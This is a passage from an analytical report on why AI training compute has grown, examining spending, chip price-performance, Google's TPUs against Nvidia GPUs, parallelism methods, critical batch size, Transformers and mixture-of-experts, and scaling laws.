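The physical factors lead to a similar figure for growth in cost. The cost of a run depends on the number of chips, their price and how long they run. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch prices of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose 15% a year. Multiplying this price growth (1.15x) by the growth in chip numbers (1.69x) and running time (1.53x) gives 3.0x a year.

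Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending, and current trends are consistent with this. Spending is growing 3.5x a year and training compute 5x a year, so spending accounts for 78% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The other 22% comes from getting more compute per dollar.

### Speed per dollar

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, and it can change quite differently from speed per chip. If a new chip is twice as fast but costs twice as much, speed per chip doubles while price-performance stays the same. A developer with a fixed budget can buy only half as many of the new chips and gets no more compute than before.

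Epoch AI calculated price-performance for all major AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, weighted by how much buyers spent on each. Price-performance rose 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. The measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it processes at a time, so a switch to lower precision doesn't count as progress by itself.

Almost all the improvement came when buyers moved from Nvidia's H100 generation to the next one, Blackwell. Until mid-2024, most of the money went on the H100 and closely related chips, and price-performance rose only 6% a year. It then grew at a rate of roughly 2x a year as buyers switched. By the end of 2025, a dollar spent on the GB300, a Blackwell chip, bought 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100.

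The pace looks ordinary over a longer period, although the second half of this period alone seems to show a dramatic acceleration. Epoch AI compares the GB300 with Nvidia's P100 from 2016 and finds about 200 times the performance at 5.5 times the price after inflation. That is 37 times as much performance per dollar, or again 49% a year over roughly nine years. Without adjusting for inflation, Del Sozzo and colleagues measured growth of 41% a year from 2007 to 2025, which is within Epoch AI's range.

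### What would change the trend

If runs stop getting longer, compute growth will slow unless another factor speeds up. How much it slows depends on which estimates one starts from:

| Starting point | Growth with longer runs | Growth with constant running time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the three separate factors | 3.6x | 2.4x |
| Top 10 models since 2018 | 4.2x | 2.7x |
| Top 5 language models since 2020 | 5x | 3.6x |

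Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, which appears to be a draft, takes a more direct approach by calculating how much compute each model's hardware could have supplied in one year. For the 19 models with enough data, that amount grew 3.2x a year, with a 90% range of 2.3x to 4.3x.

Developers could compensate by adding chips faster. The next table shows how quickly the number of chips per run must grow if speed per chip keeps rising 1.41x a year and utilisation stays the same. The second row assumes that compute growth accelerates to 8x a year.

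| Compute growth per year | If runs keep getting 1.53x longer | If running time stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 4.17x | 1.9x | 3.0x |
| 8x | 3.7x | 5.7x |

The measured rate is 1.69x. The table's required rate is 1.9x even for the existing trend, because of the same missing data as before. If runs did not get longer, developers would have to increase the number of chips about threefold every year to stay on trend, and nearly sixfold to accelerate to 8x.

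A single developer might manage that for a year or two by taking chips away from experiments. It could not last, because the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only about 2.5x a year. If runs stayed the same length, the largest run's share of the world's new chips would have to more than triple each year.

Faster chips are even less likely to cause a lasting acceleration. If training runs stayed the same length and the number of chips kept growing at its usual 1.69x a year, speed per chip would have to grow 4.7x a year for training compute to grow 8x. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could double the speed per chip, but only once.

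## Whether Google's TPU changed the trend

Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip designed specifically for neural networks, is the best-known candidate for hardware that changed the trend. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that TPUs, faster connections between chips and new training methods had together greatly raised the limits on training runs in 2016 and 2017. The largest training run in OpenAI's data was for AlphaGo Zero, from Google's sister company DeepMind. Google later moved over 90% of its training to TPUs, according to *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023). If TPUs removed a limit that GPUs could not have removed, compute might have grown faster ever since.

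OpenAI's post doesn't go that far, since it attributes most of the growth to researchers using more chips in parallel and paying for them.

If the stronger claim is true, growth in training compute should have sped up when Google began training on TPUs. TPUs should also have been faster than GPUs of the same year, or cheaper for the same speed, by a margin that kept widening. And the models Google trained on TPUs should lie above the trend line for other companies' models.

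### How a TPU multiplies matrices

To run a layer of a neural network, a chip multiplies a list of inputs by a grid of parameters and adds up the products in each column. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) explains that reading numbers from a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than the arithmetic. TPUs avoid most of those reads with a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that each hold one parameter and pass numbers directly to their neighbours.

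Suppose a 2×2 array holds the parameters 1 and 4 in its top row and 5 and 6 in its bottom row, and the inputs are 2 and 3. The array should produce 2×1 + 3×5 = 17 and 2×4 + 3×6 = 26. The 2 enters the top row from the left, and one clock cycle later the 3 enters the bottom row. Each cell multiplies the input by its parameter, adds the sum arriving from above, then passes the new sum down and the input to the right.

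| Cycle | Top left (1) | Top right (4) | Bottom left (5) | Bottom right (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2×1 = 2 | – | – | – |
| 2 | free for the next input | 2×4 = 8 | 2 + 3×5 = 17 | – |
| 3 | – | free for the next input | free for the next input | 8 + 3×6 = 26 |

With a steady stream of inputs, every cell works in every cycle. The first TPU had 256 × 256 = 65,536 cells, so 256 cells used each input it read from memory. Each cell did one multiplication and one addition per cycle. At 700 million cycles a second, that gives 65,536 × 2 × 7 × 10^8 = 9.2 × 10^13 operations a second.

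A bigger array can be slower, because matrices rarely fill it exactly. One of Google's language networks used a 600×600 matrix, which a 256×256 array covers in nine steps, taking 18 microseconds. A 512×512 array would need four steps, but each would take four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds. Google's later training chips have several 128×128 arrays instead of one large one.

TPUs also save space and energy through low precision. The first one worked mainly with 8-bit whole numbers, which are usually accurate enough to run a finished network but make training difficult, because training adds up many tiny adjustments. Google's paper on the next two generations, *A Domain-Specific Supercomputer for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2020), describes bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers the same range of sizes as a 32-bit number but keeps fewer significant digits. The area of a multiplier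 grows with the square of the number of significant bits, which is 8 in bfloat16 and 11 in the standard 16-bit format, so a bfloat16 multiplier takes about half the area (8² ÷ 11² ≈ 0.53). The chip still adds up the products in 32 bits.

The third feature is the network. Chips that share a training run must combine their adjustments after every step, and a slow network leaves them idle. Google gave each second-generation TPU four direct links to its neighbours and connected 256 chips in a grid whose edges wrap around, which it calls a pod. In the third generation, four of six Google production models reached 96 to 99% of the ideal speed-up on 1,024 chips. The other two, which relied heavily on looking up entries in large tables, reached only 14% and 40%.

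### From one chip to pods of 9,600

Google started the TPU project in 2013, after projecting that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its data centres. It designed, built and installed the first chip in 15 months. That chip could only run trained networks (inference), and Google bought ordinary GPUs for training.

| Generation | Year | Peak operations per second, per chip | Chips per pod |
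|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v1, inference only | 2015 | 9.2 × 10^13 (8-bit) | – |
| TPU v2, first to train | 2017 | 4.6 × 10^13 (16-bit) | 256 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 1.2 × 10^14 (16-bit) | 1,024 |
| TPU v4 | 2020 | 2.8 × 10^14 (16-bit) | 4,096 |
| Ironwood (v7) | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^15 (8-bit) | 9,216 |
| TPU 8t, for training | 2026 | 1.3 × 10^16 (4-bit) | 9,600 |

The last two speeds are Google's pod totals divided by the number of chips in each pod. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* gives 42.5 × 10^18 operations a second for an Ironwood pod. Google announced TPU 8t in April 2026 alongside an inference chip, TPU 8i. The total for a TPU 8t pod is 121 × 10^18 operations a second, which Amin Vahdat describes in Google's announcement, *Our eighth generation TPUs*, as nearly three times the previous pod's performance.

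Much of that gain probably comes from lower precision. The 121 × 10^18 figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*, while Ironwood's appears to be for 8-bit. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so a TPU 8t pod would probably reach about 60 × 10^18 in 8-bit arithmetic, or 1.4 times Ironwood's speed.

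Peak speed per TPU chip, converted to 16-bit arithmetic in the same way, grew 1.5x a year from TPU v3 to Ironwood. Nvidia's chips improved at the same rate from the V100 to the H100.

Pods' peak speed grew much faster at first, rising almost a hundredfold from 2017 to 2020. That is 4.6x a year, as fast as training compute itself. Growth then slowed to 1.8x a year from TPU v4 to Ironwood, which makes the claim much harder to defend. Over the whole eight years, growth averaged 2.6x a year, close to the 2.5x that Epoch AI found for leading AI supercomputers of all kinds.

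Few jobs needed a whole pod. Jouppi and colleagues report that on one day in November 2022, about 8% of the groups of TPU v4 chips in use had 2,048 chips or more, and 29% had fewer than 64.

### The breaks come at the wrong times

Growth in training compute sped up around 2010, five years before Google installed its first TPU and seven years before TPU v2, the first that could train models. The next well-supported change in the growth rate, around January 2018, came soon after TPU v2 but was a slowdown.

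The steep rise just before that doesn't depend on TPUs either. Google's two very large projects of 2016, Neural Architecture Search and the translation system GNMT, both used GPUs for training. OpenAI's estimate for GNMT starts from a nine-day run on 96 Nvidia K80s. Google used its first-generation TPU for GNMT only to run the finished system.

In Epoch AI's current table, the record for training compute barely rose from GNMT to August 2019, although Google could by then train on pods of 1,024 TPUs. By these figures, the TPU's first two years as a training chip were among the slowest for growth in the record since 2010.

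Growth among the largest language models slowed to about 5x a year around 2020, when TPU v4 entered service. This counts against the possibility that the TPU's effect was delayed until Google had TPU v4 and began training large language models. A delay was plausible because Google's engineers considered TPU v3 poorly suited to these models. They wrote that its fixed, two-dimensional network made it hard to divide a large model efficiently, and that they lacked enough chips to train one in reasonable time. Epoch AI's kinked line for all notable models steepens in December 2018, but it fits no better than a straight line.

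### TPUs against GPUs of the same year

Google's papers compare each TPU generation with the Nvidia chip of its time on MLPerf, a set of standard training tasks for which both companies submit results.

| TPU | Nvidia chip | TPU's peak speed relative to Nvidia's | TPU's measured speed relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 (2017) | V100 (2017) | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| v3 (2018) | V100 (2017) | 0.98 | 0.95 |
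| v4 (2020) | A100 (2020) | 0.88 | 1.15–1.67 |

The first TPU that could train models was about half as fast as the GPU of the same year. TPU v3 matched its GPU rival, and TPU v4 was faster than the A100 on the two tasks for which Google's engineers compared systems of similar size, using results that Nvidia itself had submitted. Part of TPU v4's lead comes from power limits on the A100. In one test, the A100's software held its clock to an average of 1,280 MHz, below the 1,410 MHz used to calculate its official peak. At that speed, the A100's peak is about 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, almost the same as TPU v4's.

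The V100 already had Nvidia's Tensor Cores, so Google and Nvidia put much the same idea into training chips in the same year. The first TPU had been in service for two years by then, so it may have encouraged Nvidia to add Tensor Cores, but the dates alone aren't enough to show that it did.

In Google's 2020 paper, TPU v3 was also more than four times as fast as the V100 on six of Google's own production models. TPU v3 ran them at 1.8 times the speed of TPU v2, and the V100 at only 0.4 times. The gap was this large mainly because Google's programmers hadn't adapted the models to the GPU's 16-bit format, so the GPU ran them in 32-bit arithmetic, which is eight times slower. The advantage was real for those programs inside Google, but it is little evidence of how the chips themselves compare.

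Ironwood shows no sign of a later jump. Its peak speed is about 2.3 times that of the H100, which came out three years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The usual growth of 1.41x a year for chips in frontier training runs would have made it 2.8 times as fast. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom's chief executive claimed that TPU 8i performs as well as or better than its contemporary, Nvidia's Vera Rubin. Broadcom, a US company, supplies TPUs to Google and so has an incentive to overstate their performance, but it doesn't claim to be a generation ahead.

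TPUs did better on price. Google's engineers compared TPU v2 and v3 with the V100 on chip area, power use and Google's rental prices, and concluded that the TPUs cost half to three quarters as much. TPU v3 was about as fast as the V100, so it provided 1.3 to 1.9 times as much training per dollar. Price-performance has lately improved by 49% a year, which makes this a head start of 7 to 19 months. It would shift Google's trend line up once without making it steeper. These cost measures are rough, since Google set the rental prices itself.

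The network's contribution is harder to estimate. TPU v4 pods use optical switches that can route connections around broken machines, which makes a run on thousands of chips practical. The switches also helped one large language model train at about 60% of peak speed on average, compared with the 30 to 50% that Epoch AI considers typical. But when Google's engineers simulated TPU v4 with InfiniBand, a network common in GPU clusters, they estimated that overall training might slow by as little as 10%. They thought losing the optical switches' flexibility and reliability would matter more.

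### Google's own models

Google moved its training to TPUs while OpenAI and Meta kept training mostly on GPUs, which is close to a natural experiment. If TPUs sped up the growth of training compute, the compute used to train Google's largest models should have grown faster than that used for OpenAI's and Meta's.

They didn't. Epoch AI found that the training compute of Google's top models grew 4.9x a year from July 2012 to May 2024, compared with 5.3x for OpenAI's since 2017 and 7.1x for Meta's since 2015. The series for Google includes DeepMind throughout. It starts five years before TPU v2, so an acceleration in 2017 could be hidden in the average, but Epoch AI also fitted curves with a break:

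| Curve | Google's top models, growth per year (90% range) | All frontier models, growth per year (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4.9x (3.8–6.1) | 5.3x (4.9–5.7) |
| Kinked line, after the break | 3.5x (2.5–9.7) | 3.3x (2.8–4.1) |
| Line with a jump, after the break | 5.2x (4.2–14.0) | 4.4x (3.7–5.3) |

Both curves put Google's break in January 2018, just after TPU v2. Growth after the break is below the straight-line rate on the kinked curve and slightly above it on the other, so the direction of the change is unclear. Both curves score better than the straight line on the Bayesian Information Criterion, by 26 and 34 points, but they predicted models left out of the fit slightly worse, so Epoch AI kept the straight line. The two Go programs, whose compute estimates are old and very high, probably also influence the fits.

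Google's rates after the break are a little higher than those for the frontier as a whole, but the ranges overlap so much that the difference means little. The frontier list also includes Google's models, so the two columns aren't independent.

Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in December 2023, was the most plausible sign of a late acceleration, because it used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration and found no decisive evidence of one. It also tried predicting Gemini's training compute from that of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on GPUs. Growth of 4x a year from GPT-3 would give 4 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2023, and 5x would give 8 × 10^25. Gemini used 5 × 10^25. Compute grew 4.2x a year from GPT-3 to Gemini and 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so Gemini, which Google trained on TPUs, was if anything slightly lower relative to the trend than GPT-4.

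Grok 3 and Grok 4, the two models that have since held the record, were trained on Nvidia GPUs. Google could have taken the lead unnoticed after early 2024, because Epoch AI's table has no compute figures for Google's later flagship models. Even so, the largest known training run has been on GPUs for most of the period since 2017.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence that Google's TPU changed the trend. OpenAI estimates that training it in 2017 took 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, far above the trend, and its workload suited Google's chips unusually well.

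The program learned Go by playing against itself. To choose a move, it searched ahead and ran many possible positions through its network, with one forward pass for each. It then trained on the positions from the finished games, which took about as much compute as three forward passes per position.

Suppose the search examines 1,000 positions per move. Producing one training example then takes 1,000 forward passes, and training on it once takes the equivalent of 3. Even if the program trains on every example ten times, self-play accounts for 1,000 ÷ 1,030, or 97%, of the compute. Leaving out self-play could therefore explain most or all of the 200-fold gap between OpenAI's estimate and Epoch AI's.

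Self-play needs no backward passes, so even the first-generation TPU, which could only run inference, could do it. The chip could run programs like AlphaGo Zero, since DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo was one of the six applications on which Jouppi and colleagues tested it in 2017. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, later ran on the second and third generations. At peak speed, 1,000 first-generation TPUs could perform 1.4 × 10^23 operations in 18 days. The same number of K80 processors, the GPUs with which Google compared the chip, would need about 19 months. By this comparison, the TPU could have made a project of this size practical sooner than GPUs would have.

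The advantage was short-lived, though. A thousand V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, could have done the same number of operations in 13 days. The games were also independent of one another, so the chips playing them rarely needed to communicate. Training a language model, by contrast, requires backward passes, higher precision and constant communication between chips, which fits OpenAI's qualification that the limits had risen "at least for some applications".

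No series of ever-larger TPU runs followed AlphaGo Zero. By OpenAI's figure, no model used more training compute than AlphaGo Zero until GPT-3 in 2020. If the lower figure is right, there was no jump, because GNMT had already used ten times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, on GPUs.

Training reasoning models has brought back some of the same conditions, because much of their reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts at problems. Inference chips such as TPU 8i could therefore contribute to training too. It is too early to see any effect on the size of the largest training runs.

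### Supply and competition

TPUs can also increase the total supply of AI chips without being better than GPUs, because Nvidia can't always meet demand and Google's chips add a second large source. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power at the end of 2025 than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, and attributes this to TPUs.

The additional supply has become very large. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents. That is twice the computing power shipped in the second quarter and more than that of Colossus 2, the largest known data centre. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, these TPUs could perform about 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP a day. In about three and a half months, they could finish a run of 7.4 × 10^27 FLOP, the size a training run would have reached by November 2026 if compute had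 grown 5x a year since GPT-4. No developer will use all of them for a single run, but hardware on this scale makes it easier to stay on trend.

The number of chips shipped rose about 65%, and the rest of the doubling came from a shift to faster chips. Doubling every quarter would mean growing 16x a year, which Broadcom could not sustain for long.

Epoch AI's 90% ranges for most chips span about a factor of two, and its estimates depend on assumptions about which TPU generations Broadcom is shipping. When Epoch AI revised those assumptions in January 2026, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose only 5%, but their estimated computing power rose 36%, according to its *Changelog*. Broadcom's shipments may also leave out TPU 8t, Google's main training chip, which Broadcom's chief executive described as the work of a competitor, MediaTek.

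Until recently, TPUs mostly increased Google's own supply. Other developers could rent them through Google's cloud, but Google was the only direct customer. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported in 2025 that Google would begin selling systems to others and that Anthropic wanted at least 1 million TPUs. If all were Ironwood chips, they would amount to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

SemiAnalysis also argues that TPUs offer so much performance for their total cost that buyers gain "even before turning one on", presumably meaning that a credible alternative helps buyers negotiate with Nvidia. If so, TPUs could also lower the price of training on GPUs, a benefit that a comparison of the two chips would miss. The argument is reasonable, but it applies mainly to the period since outside buyers gained a real alternative to Nvidia, so this effect can't account for growth in the 2010s.

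TPUs also increase the total supply of AI chips by less than the number made. Without them, Google would have bought more GPUs, as it did before 2017. TPUs and GPUs also compete for some of the same manufacturing capacity and parts, so when these are scarce, making one more TPU can mean making one fewer GPU. For example, TPU v4 and the A100 used the same generation of chip manufacturing and the same type of high-speed memory.

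### Sustaining growth or speeding it up

A developer that has to buy better chips every year to stay on trend depends on each new generation, even if none of them speeds up growth. Google has depended on TPUs to stay on trend. If TPU v3 gave Google 1.3 to 1.9 times as much training per dollar as GPUs, its training runs would have been smaller by that factor had it spent the same budget on GPUs. On a trend of 5x a year, a reduction of that size equals a delay of two to five months.

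TPUs could make compute grow faster only if their advantage kept increasing. If compute would have grown 4x a year without TPUs, and they raised the rate to 5x from 2017 onwards, the largest runs would be 1.25 times as large as without TPUs after one year, 3 times after five and 7.5 times after nine, in 2026. TPUs did improve faster than GPUs for a time, going from half the speed of the V100 in 2017 to somewhat faster than the A100 in 2020. But they started from behind, and Ironwood's speed gives no reason to think their lead kept growing.

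TPUs could still change the growth rate of training compute if they made the total number of new chips grow faster for several years. But Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter, including TPUs, has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, more slowly than during the surge of 2023.

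## Architectures and methods that let one run use more chips

A developer can use 100,000 chips in one training run only if engineers can divide the work among them, and doing so is worthwhile only if the extra compute improves the model. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) described parallelism as both a major enabler of compute growth and a limit on it, because a run that can't spread across enough devices takes too long to be practical.

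Training GPT-3 on a single Nvidia V100 would have taken about 288 years, according to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* by Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021). Finishing in two weeks would have required about 7,500 V100s, even if splitting the work among them had lost no efficiency.

### Dividing the work

Developers train a model in steps. In each step, the chips update the parameters using the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the average error on a batch of examples. Each step starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so the steps must run in order, and engineers can divide work among chips only within a step.

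Data parallelism gives every chip a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The chips average their gradients over the network, so every copy gets the same update. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate that each chip must receive almost two numbers per parameter in every step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, that is almost 40 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers.

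The exchange takes longer between servers than within one. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, gives typical speeds of hundreds of gigabytes a second between chips in one server and tens between servers. At 40 gigabytes a second, the exchange would take one second. If the computation takes four seconds, the chips spend 20% of their time waiting, unless they can start exchanging gradients before they finish computing.

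Narayanan and colleagues point out that data parallelism can't use more chips than there are examples in the batch. In its basic form, it also requires the whole model to fit on each chip. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, while the largest GPU of 2021 had 80 gigabytes of memory.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across chips. For example, to calculate 2×4 + 3×6, one chip can compute 2×4 = 8 while another computes 3×6 = 18, but they have to add their results to get 26 before the network can use the answer. In a Transformer, the chips must combine results like this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. They can't easily do other work while they combine results, because the next calculation needs the combined result.

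Engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within a group of chips that share a very fast connection. *Megatron-LM* (2019), an early implementation from Nvidia, split a model with 8 billion parameters across eight GPUs and trained 64 copies of it in parallel, using 512 GPUs in total. By 2021, a server with eight newer GPUs could handle models of up to about 20 billion parameters this way. Larger models had to span several servers, and the slower links between servers reduced training speed.

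Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers. The groups pass only intermediate results to their neighbours, which takes much less communication, but the later layers have nothing to do until the earlier ones have finished. To keep more chips busy, engineers cut the batch into microbatches and feed them in one after another, as on an assembly line. With p stages and m microbatches, the share of time that chips are idle is

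(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

With eight pipeline stages, chips are idle 88% of the time if the whole batch goes through at once, 47% if it is split into eight microbatches and 10% if it is split into 64. Very small microbatches make each chip less efficient, so a long pipeline also needs a large batch. Newer schedules can remove almost all the idle time by postponing some of the backward pass, but they use more memory.

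Narayanan and colleagues combined all three methods, using tensor parallelism inside each server, pipeline parallelism between servers and data parallelism across copies of the model. On 3,072 GPUs, they reached 52% of peak speed with a trillion-parameter model. A poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could be half as fast on the same hardware.

Fully sharded data parallelism, a later method, needs less memory than ordinary data parallelism because each chip stores only a slice of the parameters and fetches the rest just before it needs them. It takes 1.5 times as much communication, but chips can fetch parameters ahead of time. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) treats this method, ordinary data parallelism and tensor parallelism as special cases of one scheme, which lets engineers schedule each transfer separately. The team trained a model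 with 2 trillion parameters on 12,288 Nvidia GB300 GPUs at 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Tripling the number of GPUs from 4,096 lowered the speed per GPU by only 2%.

That cluster would still need about 445 days to perform the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training took. The result shows that the method scales well to about 12,000 chips, but the largest training runs already use several times as many.

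### The critical batch size

A larger batch can be split across more chips, but it doesn't always speed up learning. A gradient averaged over only a few examples is noisy, so doubling the batch makes each step almost twice as useful. Once the average is accurate, further examples hardly change it, and the chips that process them contribute almost nothing.

McCandlish and colleagues expressed the trade-off as

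(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps and E the number of examples needed to reach a given level of performance. S_min is the fewest steps that can reach it, using very large batches, and E_min is the fewest examples, using very small ones. The critical batch size is E_min / S_min. Training at that size takes twice the minimum number of both steps and examples.

Suppose that S_min is 10,000 steps and E_min is 10 million examples, which makes the critical batch size 1,000. If each chip handles ten examples per step:

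| Batch size | Chips | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |

Going from 10 chips to 100 makes training 5.5 times faster and takes 1.8 times as much compute, while going from 100 to 1,000 makes it only 1.8 times faster and takes 5.5 times as much. A developer in a hurry might still use 1,000 chips, and the run would then count as 5.5 times larger even though the model is no better.

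McCandlish and colleagues found that useful batch sizes ranged from tens of thousands of images for an image classifier to millions of game moments for a program that plays the video game Dota 2. They predicted these sizes from the gradient noise scale, which is roughly the variance of the gradient between examples divided by the square of the average gradient's size. The noise scale rises during training because the better a model gets, the more examples it takes to find a further improvement.

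Later experiments changed some details. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data. By their fitted formulas, a model ten times larger trained on the same data can use a batch only 1.2 times larger. If the data also grow tenfold, the batch can be 3 times larger.

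In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly by resuming training from saved points with different batch sizes. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. For their two models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. By starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical batch size rose, they matched an earlier training run in 43% fewer steps. Developers who relied on the noise scale may therefore have used smaller batches than they needed to.

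Even so, data parallelism alone could hardly have kept up with the growth in chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, though they cite measurements by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that suggest roughly the cube root. Training compute for frontier models has grown 4.17x a year since 2018, so the critical batch size would have grown 1.3x to 1.6x a year. The number of chips grew 1.69x a year, and each chip also became faster.

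### The Transformer and mixture-of-experts

Before 2017, most language systems were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. The result for each token depends on the result for the previous one, so a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 consecutive operations per layer, no matter how many chips are available.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the Transformer, which replaced this process with attention. Attention compares all the tokens in a passage with one another at once, so the number of consecutive operations per layer doesn't depend on the passage's length. The whole text is available during training, so the network can predict every token in parallel, while a mask hides later tokens from each prediction.

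Large runs were possible with recurrent networks. GNMT, the largest model before the Transformer by Epoch AI's current figures, was recurrent. Developers could give different passages to different chips, although Vaswani and colleagues noted that memory limits how many long passages fit in a batch. The Transformer also let developers divide the work within a passage, and each chip could do more of its work as large matrix multiplications, which suit GPUs and TPUs.

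Transformers also seem to gain more from additional compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared them with LSTMs, the most common type of recurrent network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If that pattern holds at larger scales, developers had much less reason to train a very large LSTM than a very large transformer. But the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so any conclusion about frontier models is an extrapolation.

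Mixture-of-experts models can grow without a proportional increase in training compute, because a small network called a router picks only a few of the sub-networks, or experts, for each token. Suppose a model has 64 experts with a billion parameters each and uses two of them for each token. Its experts hold 64 billion parameters in total, but by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter, training them takes 12 billion FLOP per token instead of 384 billion.

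Engineers can put the experts on different chips and send each token to the chips that hold its experts. As Fan and colleagues point out, a token that uses two experts goes to at most two chips, however many chips share the experts. This lets engineers spread a layer across many more chips than tensor parallelism allows.

It's less clear that mixture-of-experts makes training runs larger. For a fixed number of parameters and tokens, it reduces training compute. Compute rises only if developers use the savings to train on more data or build larger models. Each expert also processes only part of the batch, so its matrix multiplications are smaller and less efficient.

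### Scaling laws and the case for larger budgets

Developers also needed a reason to think that a larger run would be worth the money. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that more compute seemed to improve performance predictably in many areas. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a power law for language models in which loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, is roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute. Ten times as much compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. This is a small gain for the money, but the pattern was regular enough that developers could use cheap experiments to estimate how well a much larger model would do.

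In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the Chinchilla study, which separated the effects of model size and data:

L = L₀ + a / N^α + b / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second and third terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data. The constants a, b, α and β come from fitting the formula to many training runs.

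Training compute C is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so with a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. The best N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D to C^(α/(α+β)), where α and β are the exponents on N and D in the fitted loss formula. Hoffmann and colleagues found that these two powers of C were about equal, so parameters and tokens should both grow with the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, a model should be 3.2 times as large and train on 3.2 times as much data. For the same increase, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much data.

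For the models that Hoffmann and colleagues studied, the best ratio was roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Compute is then 6 × N × 20N = 120N². GPT-3's budget of 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP gives N = √(3.1 × 10^23 / 120), or about 51 billion parameters:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as trained | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Same compute, by the Chinchilla rule | 51 billion | 1.0 trillion | 20 |

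By this rule, GPT-3 had more than three times too many parameters for its training compute.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph infer from the Chinchilla results that the part of the loss above L₀ is inversely proportional to the sixth root of compute. If compute grew 5x in a year, that part would shrink by about 24%. A developer could weigh this gain against the price of a larger run before paying for it, but the formula doesn't predict how much customers would pay for a lower loss.

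Scaling laws probably made GPT-3's large training run easier to justify, but they weren't the only reason for it. OpenAI released GPT-3, which broke the record for training compute by a wide margin, four months after its researchers published the first scaling laws. That timing suggests the laws influenced budgets, but OpenAI must have been planning a run of that size for some time, and it already expected more compute to help.

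Both laws are now mainly of historical interest as recipes. Later research, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, traced Kaplan and colleagues' advice to their testing small models, leaving out some parameters, and using a warm-up phase of fixed length at the start of training. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is no longer standard, as many developers train smaller models on more data, partly because small models are cheaper to serve. The formula also covers only pre-training, so developers can't use it to decide how much compute to use for post-training.

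### Whether the methods raised the growth rate

If any of these methods had permanently sped up growth, the trend line for the largest runs should have become steeper soon after developers adopted it.

| Date | Method | Growth in the largest training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Very large batches | Slowed around January 2018 |
| June 2017 | Transformer | Record almost flat until August 2019 |
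| September 2019 | Tensor parallelism in *Megatron-LM* | Record rose 36-fold by May 2020 |
| January 2020 | Scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues | Part of the same rise |
| April 2021 | Data, tensor and pipeline parallelism combined | Steady at about 5x a year |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla scaling law | Steady at about 5x a year |

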